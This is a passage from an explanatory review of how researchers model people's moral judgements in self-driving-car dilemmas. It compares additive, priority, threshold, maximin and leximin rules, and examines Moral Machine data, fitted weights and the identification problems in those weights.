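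The seventh study avoided this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 participants each made 84 decisions under software-enforced limits, and Frank and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis. The results are odds ratios, where a value of 2 means a feature doubles the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians. Having to answer quickly multiplied the odds by 0.71, a weaker effect than the 0.44 in the first study.

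This study also best measures how the number of lives weighs against other considerations. Having two passengers instead of one multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 2.24, and having four multiplied them by 4.59. Having two pedestrians instead of one multiplied those odds by 0.52, and having four by 0.21. These figures are close to 2, 4, ½ and ¼, so the odds were roughly proportional to the ratio of passengers to pedestrians, and doubling either group about doubled the odds of saving it.

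Other features had effects of similar size. Imagining oneself as the passenger instead of the pedestrian multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 2.87, more than adding a second passenger did. A pedestrian crossing on red multiplied those odds by 3.63. In the running case, three people are crossing on red and two on green. By the pattern above, that ratio should multiply the odds of saving the three by about 1.5, which is not enough to outweigh the effect of the red light. These participants would probably have kept the car on course and killed the three. This is an extrapolation, because every dilemma in the study asked participants to choose between passengers and pedestrians.

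The two research teams also got opposite answers to what looks like the same question. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian. In the first of Frank and colleagues' studies, 64% of those who answered slowly and 79% of those who answered quickly sacrificed the passenger. Both samples were American, but the surveys differed in wording, pictures and time limits, among other things, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. When the numbers on each side are equal, people may have no firm view about whether to save the passenger or the pedestrian, and small details of the survey may determine their answers.

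### The dispute over forced choice

The most direct challenge to the Moral Machine's method is that it never lets people say a feature should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that forcing people to choose between, say, men and women makes them appear to want unequal treatment. They recruited samples that roughly matched the US and British populations, and analysed the answers of 2,352 people. About half had to say which group a self-driving car should kill and which it should save. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

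When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, although age has the third-largest AMCE in the Moral Machine.

In *Reply to*, the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) accepts that its respondents had no way to state a preference for equality. But the team points out that someone who thought cars should be blind to age could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. The team also criticises the wording of the new option, which did not mention killing, although the first two options did. It suggests that the new option could have been described just as accurately as the car killing children and elderly people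 indiscriminately, which sounds much less appealing.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated this criticism. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Awad and colleagues reply that the new wording did have an effect, since the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording clearly changes the size of the majority, but the majorities for gender, fitness and status are too large to be explained by wording alone.

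The objection has much less force for the number of lives. Bigman and Gray themselves distinguish personal features, such as age and gender, from structural features of the situation, and they class number as structural. Of the eight questions in their first study, the one about number was the only one where equal treatment was not the most common answer. In a third study, they asked 993 Americans to choose between a car that considers only structural features, including how many people it would save, and a car that also considers personal features. The first car was the choice of 89.9%. This is good evidence that people don't want cars to consider personal features, but since both cars counted lives, it doesn't show whether people want cars to do that.

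The reply adds evidence from the Moral Machine itself. After a session, users could set a slider for each of the nine attributes to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, answers for the number of lives leaned clearly towards saving more, and the midpoint was not the most common position. The midpoint was the most common position for social status, even though the same users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. However, the site initially set each slider to an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier answers, which may have nudged people towards repeating those preferences. Awad and colleagues partly address this by analysing each slider using only the users who moved it, and the preference for saving more lives was just as clear.

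So the preference for saving more people does not depend on forced choice the way the preference for saving women does. But the option of equal treatment is ambiguous when the groups differ in size. Treating men and women equally plainly means ignoring gender, but treating a large group and a small one equally could mean giving both groups the same chance, perhaps by tossing a coin, or giving every life the same weight, in which case the car would save the larger group. Two people who chose equal treatment for number could therefore want the car to do different things, and researchers cannot tell them apart from their answers to Bigman and Gray's question.

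## Rules that add up the value of those saved

People who follow different rules can save the larger group equally often, so researchers can't tell from an average effect which rule someone follows. Researchers can learn more by writing down a rule, fitting it to some of the decisions, and counting how many of the remaining decisions it predicts. They usually start with an additive rule, which scores each option by a weighted sum of its features and picks the option with the higher score.

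Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths fitted several additive rules to 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). They refined the best one in a follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which PNAS published in 2020. Both papers use only dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

### From weights to choices

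In the basic version, the value of saving a side is the sum of the utilities of the characters on it:

v = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u₂₀n₂₀

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is the utility, or weight, of one of them. If everyone applied this rule with the same weights, everyone would save the side with the higher value. Real respondents disagree, so Agrawal and colleagues turn the two values into a probability with the logistic choice formula:

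P(left side saved) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right)) = 1 / (1 + e^−[v(left) − v(right)])

The probability depends only on the difference between the values. It is 0.5 when the difference is 0. Each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The economist Daniel McFadden proved that choices follow this formula if people add up values as the rule describes but make random errors with a particular distribution. Fitting the rule means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

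To represent moral principles, Agrawal and colleagues add a second sum:

v = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the weight of the principle. They include two principles. A side loses value if the car would have to swerve to save it, on the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. It also loses value if its pedestrians are crossing illegally, on the view that people who knowingly break the law give up some of its protection.

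In the running case, suppose for illustration that a group's score gains 1 for each adult, loses 0.8 if the group is crossing on red, and loses 0.5 if saving it requires a swerve. The three adults on red are in the car's path, so saving them requires a swerve and scores 3 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.7. Saving the two on green scores 2. The difference of −0.3 gives a probability of 0.43 that a respondent saves the three.

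| Adults on red, in the car's path | Adults on green | Score for saving those on red | Score for saving those on green | Probability of saving those on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 2 | 0.85 |

A car that always picked the higher score would stay on course and kill the three, but it would swerve to save four or five. The two penalties together are worth 1.3 adults, so it takes two extra lives to outweigh them. A car following the life-counting rule would swerve in every row, and one following the ban on intervening would never swerve.

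No additive rule with finite weights is equivalent to a ban on swerving, because a large enough group will always outweigh the penalty for swerving. But the Moral Machine's groups were too small to reveal the difference, because a penalty worth more than four adults would keep the car on course in every choice between groups of adults. Agrawal and colleagues call their two principles deontological, but a deontologist who believes in constraints would not accept a principle that one or two more pedestrians can outweigh.

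The probability of 0.43 is also ambiguous. It could mean that 43% of people would always save the three, or that each person would save them 43% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues fit one set of weights to everyone's decisions, so their results describe a population and may not describe any individual in it.

### Five models of the same decisions

Agrawal and colleagues compared four additive rules with a neural network. They fitted each model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

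| Model | What it allows | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Weight | One weight for every character | 57.1% | 0.616 |
| Animals vs. People | One weight for humans and another for animals | 63.0% | 0.702 |
| Utilitarian | A separate weight for each of the twenty character types | 73.2% | 0.780 |
| Expanded | The same, plus penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% | 0.826 |
| Neural network | Any pattern it can learn from the same information | 77.4% | 0.845 |

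Accuracy is the share of test decisions that a model predicts correctly. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks decisions by the chance that the respondent saved the left side. It is the probability that a randomly chosen decision where the respondent saved the left side ranks above a randomly chosen one where the respondent saved the right. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

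The purpose of the network is to show how predictable the decisions are. It can value a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right, and it can let the importance of one feature depend on any of the others. It needs a lot of data to benefit from this flexibility. The additive rules did well even with only as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment provides, and the network outperformed them only with more than about 100,000 decisions.

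The model called "Utilitarian" can give each character type any weight, including a negative one, so it differs from the life-counting rule. It would save one doctor over two homeless people if the weight for a doctor were more than twice the weight for a homeless person. In the follow-up's final rule, a criminal has a weight of −0.093, so adding a criminal to a group lowers the character sum. Equal Weight corresponds to the life-counting rule, except that it also counts a dog or a cat as one life. Animals vs. People stops counting pets the same as people, and most of its improvement probably comes from dilemmas between humans and pets, where Equal Weight does no better than chance.

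The fitted utilities in the "Utilitarian" model measure how readily respondents save one type of character over another, not anyone's well-being, so the model is not utilitarian in the philosophers' sense either. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses the same confusion in a similar model by Kim and co-authors, who infer the utilities that respondents implicitly assign to victims' characteristics, on the assumption that respondents decide in a utilitarian way. But utilitarianism is a claim about which actions are ethical, and a model can predict people's choices without showing that those choices meet that standard.

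### Why counting lives predicts only 57%

Equal Weight predicts people's choices only seven percentage points better than chance because most Moral Machine dilemmas have equal numbers on both sides. In those dilemmas it gives both sides the same score, so its prediction is random. Its low accuracy is therefore not evidence that people hardly care about numbers.

A rough calculation shows how well it does when the numbers differ. Of the thirteen dilemmas in a session, the numbers always differ in the two from the Utilitarianism dimension and sometimes differ in the random one. If the random dilemma draws a size from one to five for each side separately, with every size equally likely, the sizes will differ four times in five. That makes 2.8 dilemmas in 13, or 21.5%. Let a be the accuracy of Equal Weight in those dilemmas, and suppose its guesses in the rest are right half the time. Then

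0.571 = 0.215 × a + 0.785 × 0.5

and a is about 0.83. So when one side has more characters, the rule that always saves the larger side predicts roughly 83% of decisions.

This is only an estimate. Awad and colleagues do not explain how the generator chooses the sizes in a random dilemma, and if the sizes differ only half the time, the estimate rises to 87%. The estimate also assumes that the pedestrian dilemmas contain the same mix of dimensions as the whole experiment. It is even more sensitive to how often the guesses were right. If they were right 52% of the time, perhaps because of some imbalance between left and right in the data, the estimate would fall to 76%.

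The AUC is a partial check because it counts a tie as half a success, regardless of how the model guesses. An AUC of 0.616 implies an accuracy of about 80% on the same 21.5% of dilemmas. This is slightly above the three quarters implied by the Moral Machine's average effect for number, but that average also covers dilemmas with passengers.

A model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the dilemmas used to test it. In the follow-up, Agrawal and colleagues also tested a rule that contains only the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing. It predicted 63.0% of decisions, more than Equal Weight did in the first paper. But every dilemma has one side that requires a swerve, and many include signals, so the rule's predictions are rarely left to chance. Its higher accuracy does not show that people care more about traffic signals than about saving lives.

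Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, generated their own dilemmas for simulated participants and gave each dilemma a 75% chance of having equal numbers on both sides, so that the totals would not dominate every decision. Accuracy on such a test is weak evidence of how a rule would perform in real accidents, where group sizes are not controlled.

### Where simple addition fails

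The Expanded model was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the network, but it made some large and systematic mistakes. In one dilemma, an elderly woman is crossing on red in the car's path, and a cat is crossing on green in the other lane. The model predicted that 31% of respondents would save the woman, but 67% did. The network predicted 62%. The model's penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together exceeded the difference in value between an elderly woman and a cat.

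An additive rule gives crossing on a red light the same penalty whoever is in the other group, but respondents seem to care less about the red light when the alternative is to save a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a feature for dilemmas between humans and animals. They found similar mistakes in dilemmas between old and young. Both distinctions were among the six dimensions built into the Moral Machine experiment, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six at once as "problem types", including "more versus less". Accuracy rose to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's 77.4%. The paper does not report how much "more versus less" contributed on its own.

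"More versus less" could contribute to a model that already adds up the characters on each side, because under simple addition a given extra person always adds the same amount. With a weight of 1 per adult, each additional adult multiplies the odds of saving the group by 2.7, whether that adult is the second or the fifth. Frank and colleagues' laboratory results do not fit this pattern. A second passenger multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 2.24, and having four passengers instead of one multiplied them by 4.59. If each extra passenger had had the same effect as the second, the figure for four would have been 2.24³, or about 11. The Moral Machine's average effects also grow more slowly as the difference in numbers increases.

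A "more versus less" feature gives the larger side a fixed bonus, however much larger it is. The first extra person therefore adds more than each later one, which is closer to how people respond. Using the logarithm of a group's size as a feature could have a similar effect. The additive form puts few limits on how a rule treats numbers, because the researcher chooses which features to add up.

Unlike the basic model, however, a model with problem types makes the value of saving a group depend on who is in the other group. It can therefore rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This doesn't matter in a survey where the car always has two options, but a real car might have three, and its designer would then need an additional way to choose.

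### Refining the rule against the network

In the follow-up, Agrawal and colleagues turned this search for mistakes into a general method and applied it to 15,226,477 decisions. With so much data, a model's predictions often differ most from the recorded answers in dilemmas where those answers are strange. In the worst case, 99.4% of 649 respondents appear to have chosen to kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans. The 99.4% figure is almost certainly an error or a fluke, and researchers should not change a model of moral judgement to fit it.

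They therefore compared the additive rule with the network's predictions. Suppose each recorded answer y is the true tendency f plus random noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of a rule g is then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

and the noise contributes σ² however good the rule is. A network trained on millions of decisions averages out much of the noise, so where it disagrees with the rule, the rule is more likely to be wrong. The method is called scientific regret minimization because it concentrates on errors that a better rule could have avoided.

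| Model in the follow-up | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid (Utilitarian plus the two principles) | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with the six problem types | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Final rule, after four rounds | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The last row gives the accuracy of always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma. Because people disagree, even this method is right only 80.4% of the time, and that figure is slightly too high because the majority answers come from the same responses being predicted. The relevant scale therefore runs from 50% to about 80%, and the final rule gets most of the way to the top.

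An automatic search did less well, reaching 75.8%. Agrawal and colleagues started with every combination of two or three basic features and used a statistical procedure to discard the ones that didn't help, which left 181. They estimate that expressing a distinction like "more versus less" would take combinations of at least twenty features, because it depends on all the characters on both sides at once.

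The follow-up also tested additivity more directly. Under an additive rule, adding the same person to both sides changes nothing, because that person's weight cancels out. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a boy and there were no signals, respondents saved him over an elderly man 83% of the time. Adding an adult man to each side barely changed the figure, to 80%. When the boy was crossing on red, adding the men lowered it from 64% to 52%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for ignoring a signal but hold an accompanying adult responsible.

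They report that a new preregistered experiment confirmed this effect. It found significant differences in three of the four comparisons where they expected one, but the published table shows those differences going the opposite way. For the boy on red, for example, it gives 64% without the added adult and 71% with him. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect did not replicate. The finding that respondents are less willing to save criminals than other people when the alternative is a dog looks much more secure, since the gap was between 9 and 24 percentage points in all eighteen comparisons.

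### What the weight on number means

In some additive models, the fitted weight on the number of lives has no meaning by itself, so it does not measure how much that number matters.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes each option by 23 features. Twenty are the counts of each character type, two record the option's legality and whether those affected are passengers or pedestrians, and the last is the total number of characters. The total is simply the sum of the twenty counts. Let γ be the weight on the total N, and let uᵢ be the weight on the count nᵢ. These features contribute

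γN + u₁n₁ + … + u₂₀n₂₀

to an option's score. Now add any constant t to γ and subtract t from every uᵢ. The score changes by

tN − t(n₁ + … + n₂₀) = 0

because the counts add up to N. Every option keeps exactly the same score, so every choice and every probability stays the same. No amount of data can distinguish the two lists of weights, and γ could be positive, zero or negative. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

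The data can determine γ + uᵢ, which is the full effect of adding one character of type i. To say anything about γ alone, a researcher has to adopt a convention. Suppose there are only two types of character, that adding a man raises a score by 1, and that adding a dog raises it by 0.2. Four conventions then give four different weights on number:

| Convention | Weight on number | Weight on a man | Weight on a dog |
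|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the total out | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Measure other characters against a man | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Make the character weights average zero | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Keep the sum of the squared weights as small as possible | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

In the running case, all four rules give a score of 3 for saving the three adults and 2 for saving the two, before any penalties. The first and second rows describe the same person. Someone who read only the first might conclude that this person cares about who is saved and not how many, while someone who read only the second might conclude that, among men, the person cares only about numbers.

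*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* fits each voter's weights by maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the voter's answers most probable. There is always a whole line of equally good solutions, and the program reports one of them. Which one it reports does not change any decision the system makes, even after it averages the voters' weights. It does matter for interpreting the weights, or for comparing the weight on number between two people or two countries. Both lists of weights must then follow the same convention, and the software may have set one without anybody noticing.

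A similar problem seems to affect the follow-up by Agrawal and colleagues. Its final rule has about 200 weights, three of which concern the larger group's advantage when there are no signals. The weight is 0.800 for "More vs. Less", 0.498 for the larger side when the car is heading for it, and −0.302 for the smaller side when the car is heading for that side. The first weight equals the second minus the third, and the corresponding weights for the other distinctions follow the same pattern, apart from rounding. One would expect this if the three features were redundant and the software library had picked the smallest weights that fit, as it does by default.

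If so, "More vs. Less" could have a weight of 0, with the other two changed to 1.298 and −1.102, and the rule would make exactly the same choices. Either way, being the larger group is worth 1.298 when the car is heading for that group and 1.102 when it is heading for the other one, in addition to the value of the extra characters themselves. An extra man has a weight of 0.339, so the first one adds about 1.4 to 1.6 to the larger group's advantage and each later one adds only 0.339. This fits the evidence that the first extra life changes the most answers.

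Agrawal and colleagues call the final rule "entirely interpretable" because they list every feature and its weight, but individual weights can be misleading when read alone. The weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal because most of the preference for humans is in a separate "Humans vs. Animals" weight of 1.034. In the model produced by the automatic search, which has no such feature, a man has a weight of 0.692 and a dog 0.152.

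### Weights for one person

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* uses only about 14 comparisons per voter, fewer than the number of weights to estimate, so very different sets of weights could fit the same individual's answers. The paper acknowledges that 14 may be too few to model individual voters accurately. In its simulations with 20 voters and 20 features, the fitted weights led to the right group decision among five options in 74.6% of cases when each voter made 30 comparisons, and in 88.2% when each made 100.

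Kim and co-authors reduce this difficulty by assuming that people in the same group have related values. In their model, as Wiedeman and colleagues describe it, each character has abstract features such as "human", "male" and "young", and an option's score is a weighted sum of those features. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average, so other members' answers help estimate the weights that the person's own answers leave uncertain.

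The estimates then depend partly on that assumption. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) questions whether moral values cluster around a group norm with few people far from it, and suspects that Kim and co-authors chose the distribution mainly for convenience. Sivill fitted a version of the model to the driving decisions that Faulhaber and colleagues had collected, and it predicted 82% of them. Sivill mainly argues that such results are meaningful only relative to the model's assumptions. This matters especially for the weight given to the number saved, because when two lists of weights fit the data equally well, the assumed distribution determines the estimate.

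Wiedeman and colleagues tested how much the Bayesian model of Kim and co-authors depends on its assumption that participants' weights are normally distributed. They simulated participants whose weights followed various distributions, and compared the model with a neural network that doesn't need this assumption. The network did better when the weights were not normally distributed. But every simulated participant decided by adding up weighted features, so the test could not show whether real people decide this way.

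## Rules that rank, forbid or protect the worst-off

Under an additive rule, enough extra lives outweigh any penalty for swerving or for crossing on red. Some moral views reject this, such as the view that a car should never hit people who are crossing legally to spare people who are crossing on red, even thirty of them. An engineer who wants to represent that view needs a non-additive rule.

### Priority rules

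A priority rule arranges the features in order of importance and compares the options on the first one. If one option is better on that feature, the rule picks it and ignores everything else. If the options tie, the rule compares them on the second feature, and so on. Computer scientists also call such rules lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If f₁, f₂, …, f_k are the features in order and higher values are better, the rule picks x over y when

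f_j(x) > f_j(y)

for the first j at which x and y differ.

How much the number of lives matters depends on its place in the order. If number comes first, one extra life outweighs all the other features combined, which makes this the life-counting rule with some tie-breakers for groups of equal size. If the law comes first and number second, this is the law-first rule, which would keep the car on course in the running case even if thirty people were crossing on red. Number then only breaks ties, though it might do so quite often, since two groups on the same crossing will usually have the same light.

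Suppose the designer instead ranks the law first, staying on course second and the number of people third. In every Moral Machine dilemma, exactly one of the two options requires a swerve, so the options never tie on the second feature and the rule never uses the third. Very precise measurements also make ties rare, so a rule that first compared the two groups' average ages in days would hardly ever use its second feature.

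### Constraints and thresholds

A constraint removes some options, and the rule then picks whichever remaining option saves the most lives. In the running case, a ban on swerving leaves only one option. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) includes an algorithm of this kind, named after Kant, in which the car never leaves its path to save lives. The alternative, a utilitarian algorithm named after Jeremy Bentham, steers into the path with the least severe injuries. The name Kant fits the first algorithm poorly, because deontologists need not favour staying on course, as Foot's view of the tram driver shows.

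A constraint can also rule out every option. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, mention one that a designer might impose, that a self-driving car must never strike a human. In the running case, both options break it. The designer then needs a second rule for such emergencies, which may well take the number of lives into account. A priority rule never has this problem, because it compares the options with each other instead of checking each one alone. If both groups are crossing on green, a ban on killing people who cross legally rules out both options, but the options tie under the law-first rule, so the car saves the larger group.

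Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, object to designs that make prohibited actions unavailable. They want machines that can reason about norms and justify breaking them as well as following them.

A threshold rule is one simple way to allow exceptions to a constraint. The constraint holds until enough lives are at stake, and beyond that point the choice depends on the number of lives. The designer has to decide what the threshold counts, and the two obvious options produce cars that behave differently.

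The threshold could apply to the net number of lives saved, so that the car swerves only if swerving saves at least T more people than it kills. For whole numbers of people, this is the same as an additive rule that subtracts slightly less than T lives for swerving. If T is 2, the car stays on course in the running case, where swerving would save a net one life, but it swerves to save four people on red.

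Alternatively, the threshold could apply to the total number of people in the car's path. Suppose the ban lifts once five people would die if the car didn't swerve. The car will then swerve into four people to save five, a net gain of one life, but it won't swerve into one person to save four, a net gain of three. No rule that gives one point per life and subtracts a fixed penalty for swerving can produce both choices.

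The Moral Machine's groups are too small to reveal a threshold of six or more. Faulhaber and colleagues came closer to observing thresholds. Drivers in their simulator would mount the sidewalk to save a group of two or three. But there was always one adult on the sidewalk, so the net number saved and the total rose together, and the results fit a threshold on either.

People may also set a rule aside for reasons that have little to do with numbers. Levine (2024) describes a "virtual bargain", in which someone imagines how the parties would negotiate over breaking a rule and judges it permissible only if they would agree.

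### Maximin and leximin

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position in society they would occupy, would choose its terms by maximin, the rule that makes the worst outcome as good as possible. Derek Leben applied this rule to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and takes the action for which the lowest of these probabilities is highest.

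*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about the proposal, gives an example in which a car with one passenger comes upon four pedestrians. If the car brakes and stays on course, the passenger has a 99% chance of surviving and each pedestrian has a 5% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. The lowest chance of survival for anyone is 5% if the car stays on course and 1% if it swerves, so it stays on course and hits the pedestrians.

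On these figures, an average of 1.19 people survive if the car stays and 3.97 if it swerves. The algorithm makes the car stay, which raises the worst-off person's chance of survival by four percentage points but saves nearly three fewer people on average. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve, although swerving is the better choice for a utilitarian in both versions.

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer, and this example alone gives some support to that conclusion. The blog post discusses three objections that Leben considers:

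- Survival probabilities leave out other things that may matter, such as how many years each person has left. Leben replies that a designer could include them, although the car would then need access to people's medical information.
- People may have an incentive to be badly protected, because the algorithm favours whoever is most likely to die. The post answers that such dilemmas are rare, so precautions would still pay off overall.
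- The result in the example is counterintuitive. Leben answers that any rule will sometimes give counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that we might accept this one if we really did not know which person we would be.

The appeal to ignorance is less persuasive than it sounds. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car stayed on course and a 79% chance if it swerved, so a self-interested person would surely want it to swerve. The algorithm keeps the car on course because Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that people behind the veil would use maximin, an assumption a critic will dispute.

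In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that engineers should directly solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, instead of simulating the moral psychology that evolved to solve it. On this view, evidence that most people dislike the result would not prove it wrong.

In the running case, at least one person is certain to die whichever way the car goes. The lowest survival probability is 0 for both options, so maximin gives a tie. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. Sorted from worst to best, the five people's chances of survival are

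stay: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

swerve: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

The lists first differ in third place, where swerving is better. Leximin therefore selects swerving, which saves the three adults on red and kills the two on green.

Leben's algorithm also continues after a tie. It "masks" the tied value, repeats the comparison, and chooses at random if no difference remains. If masking removes one 0 at a time from each list, the algorithm is equivalent to leximin. But the blog post describes masking as removing every occurrence of the tied value. That would leave 1, 1 for staying and 1, 1, 1 for swerving, another tie, so the car would choose at random. By the same reasoning, it would choose at random between killing one person and killing five.

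When every death is certain, leximin makes the same choice as the life-counting rule, because the option with fewer deaths has fewer zeros at the start of its list. Every death in the Moral Machine is certain, so its data can't show whether someone is counting lives or protecting the worst-off. The two rules make different choices only when people face different risks, as in Leben's example.

A designer does not have to choose between maximin and adding. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines them in a single cost function, along with a term for equal treatment. The utilitarian term is the average risk to all road users:

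J = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

The same people are present whichever path the car takes, so dividing by n does not affect which path has the lowest average risk. It does change how much each person's risk counts relative to the other terms, since that risk has a weight of one half when two people are nearby and one tenth when there are ten.

### Fitting priority rules to people's choices

In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tested whether priority rules describe how people decide. They told participants that a plane was about to crash with only one life jacket on board, and asked who should get it. Each candidate had seven features: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance.

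One jacket goes to one person, so none of the features records the number of lives saved, and the study can't show where people rank that number. The closest feature is the number of dependents, which concerns how many other people a death would affect.

The researchers recruited 700 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 673 after removing noisy data. Each participant ranked the candidates in 17 scenarios. Twelve scenarios had two candidates, four had three and one had four, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons per person.

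The candidates' features varied at random, which is an advantage over the Moral Machine for learning which features matter most to people. Mohsin and colleagues point out that most Moral Machine dilemmas focus on a single attribute. A choice between a boy and an elderly man may show that someone favours the young, but not whether age matters more to that person than health. Learning that requires a choice in which age and health favour different candidates.

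A priority rule for the life jacket ranks the seven features and sets a direction for each, such as younger over older, so there are 7! × 2⁷ = 645,120 possible rules. Mohsin and colleagues searched all of them and found that the best rule for each person matched an average of 79.8% of that person's comparisons. This is far better than chance, which they take as a sign that people may really have such priorities. But coin-flipping is the wrong benchmark, because a search through so many rules would find one that matched well over half of 30 answers even if the answers were random.

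An exhaustive search becomes impractical with many more features, so the researchers also wrote a greedy algorithm, which builds the order one feature at a time:

1. For each unused feature and each direction, it takes the remaining comparisons in which the candidates differ on that feature, and calculates the share that the feature predicts correctly.
2. It picks a feature and direction at random, with higher shares more likely to win, and adds them to the end of the order.
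3. It discards the comparisons that the new feature predicts correctly, and starts again with the rest.

The researchers ran this algorithm several times for each person and kept the run that best fitted the training data. The third step, as published, looks like a mistake, because comparisons that the new feature predicts wrongly stay in the pool and influence which feature comes next. A priority rule stops at the first feature on which the candidates differ, so no later feature could correct those predictions. The algorithm should discard every comparison that the new feature decides, whether or not it predicts it correctly.

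The greedy algorithm matched 78.2% of the answers when it could use all of them. To test how well it predicted unseen answers, the researchers split each person's comparisons into five parts, trained the algorithm on four and had it predict the fifth. Accuracy fell to 62.2%.

| Model | Fit to training answers | Accuracy on new answers | Plurality winners predicted | Borda winners predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
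| Priority rule, greedy algorithm | 78% | 62% | 52% | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% | 34% | 55% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% | 38% | 62% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% | 38% | 62% |

Logistic regression, an additive model, predicted new answers slightly better than the priority rule did. All five models learned from only about 24 comparisons per person and fitted those much better than they predicted new ones. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that priority rules may do comparably well because people decide by simple heuristics rather than by calculating a score for each candidate. That is possible, but the results are at least as consistent with people calculating scores.

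The last two columns concern group decisions. Under plurality voting, each person votes for their top candidate. Under the Borda rule, candidates earn points for their place in each person's ranking. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second earns one and third earns none. The researchers predicted every participant's ranking in 29 shared scenarios, applied each voting rule to the predictions, and checked whether the real rankings produced the same winner. In one scenario, based on four typical passengers of the *Titanic*, all 673 people voted and every model found the right winner. The other 28 had about 25 voters and three candidates each, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The difference between 59% and 62% is one scenario, so the table is weak evidence that any model is better than another.

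Mohsin and colleagues also asked participants to rate the importance of each feature from 0 to 10. These scores agreed only loosely with the best-fitting priority rules, with an average rank correlation of 0.37. When the researchers ordered the features by score and searched only for the directions, the rules matched 65.2% of answers. They conclude that choices are a better guide to people's priorities than stated importance. But the best-fitting rules, which matched 79.8%, were chosen from 645,120 candidates rather than 128, so much of the gap could come from the greater freedom to fit the data.

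### When people accept breaking a rule

A strict priority order is the same in every situation, but people's preferences often depend on context. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can represent such preferences. It consists of preference statements that hold when all else is equal, such as "I prefer red wine to white if the meal is meat". Each feature has a table of preferences, which can depend on other features, called the feature's parents.

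Awad and colleagues give the example of John, who is first in a queue when someone asks to go ahead of him. At an airport he always refuses, for security reasons. Anywhere else he agrees unless he is late. His decision has two parents, whether he is at an airport and whether he is late, and the table has one row for each combination of the two.

A CP-net ranks one outcome above another only if a series of single changes, each for the worse, leads from the first to the second. Suppose someone would rather save people crossing on green when the numbers are equal, and more people when both groups have the same signal. In the running case, saving the three is better on number but worse on legality than saving the two. No series of worsening changes leads from either outcome to the other, so the network does not rank them. It may accurately record what the person has said, but a car would still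 need a rule for which feature takes priority.

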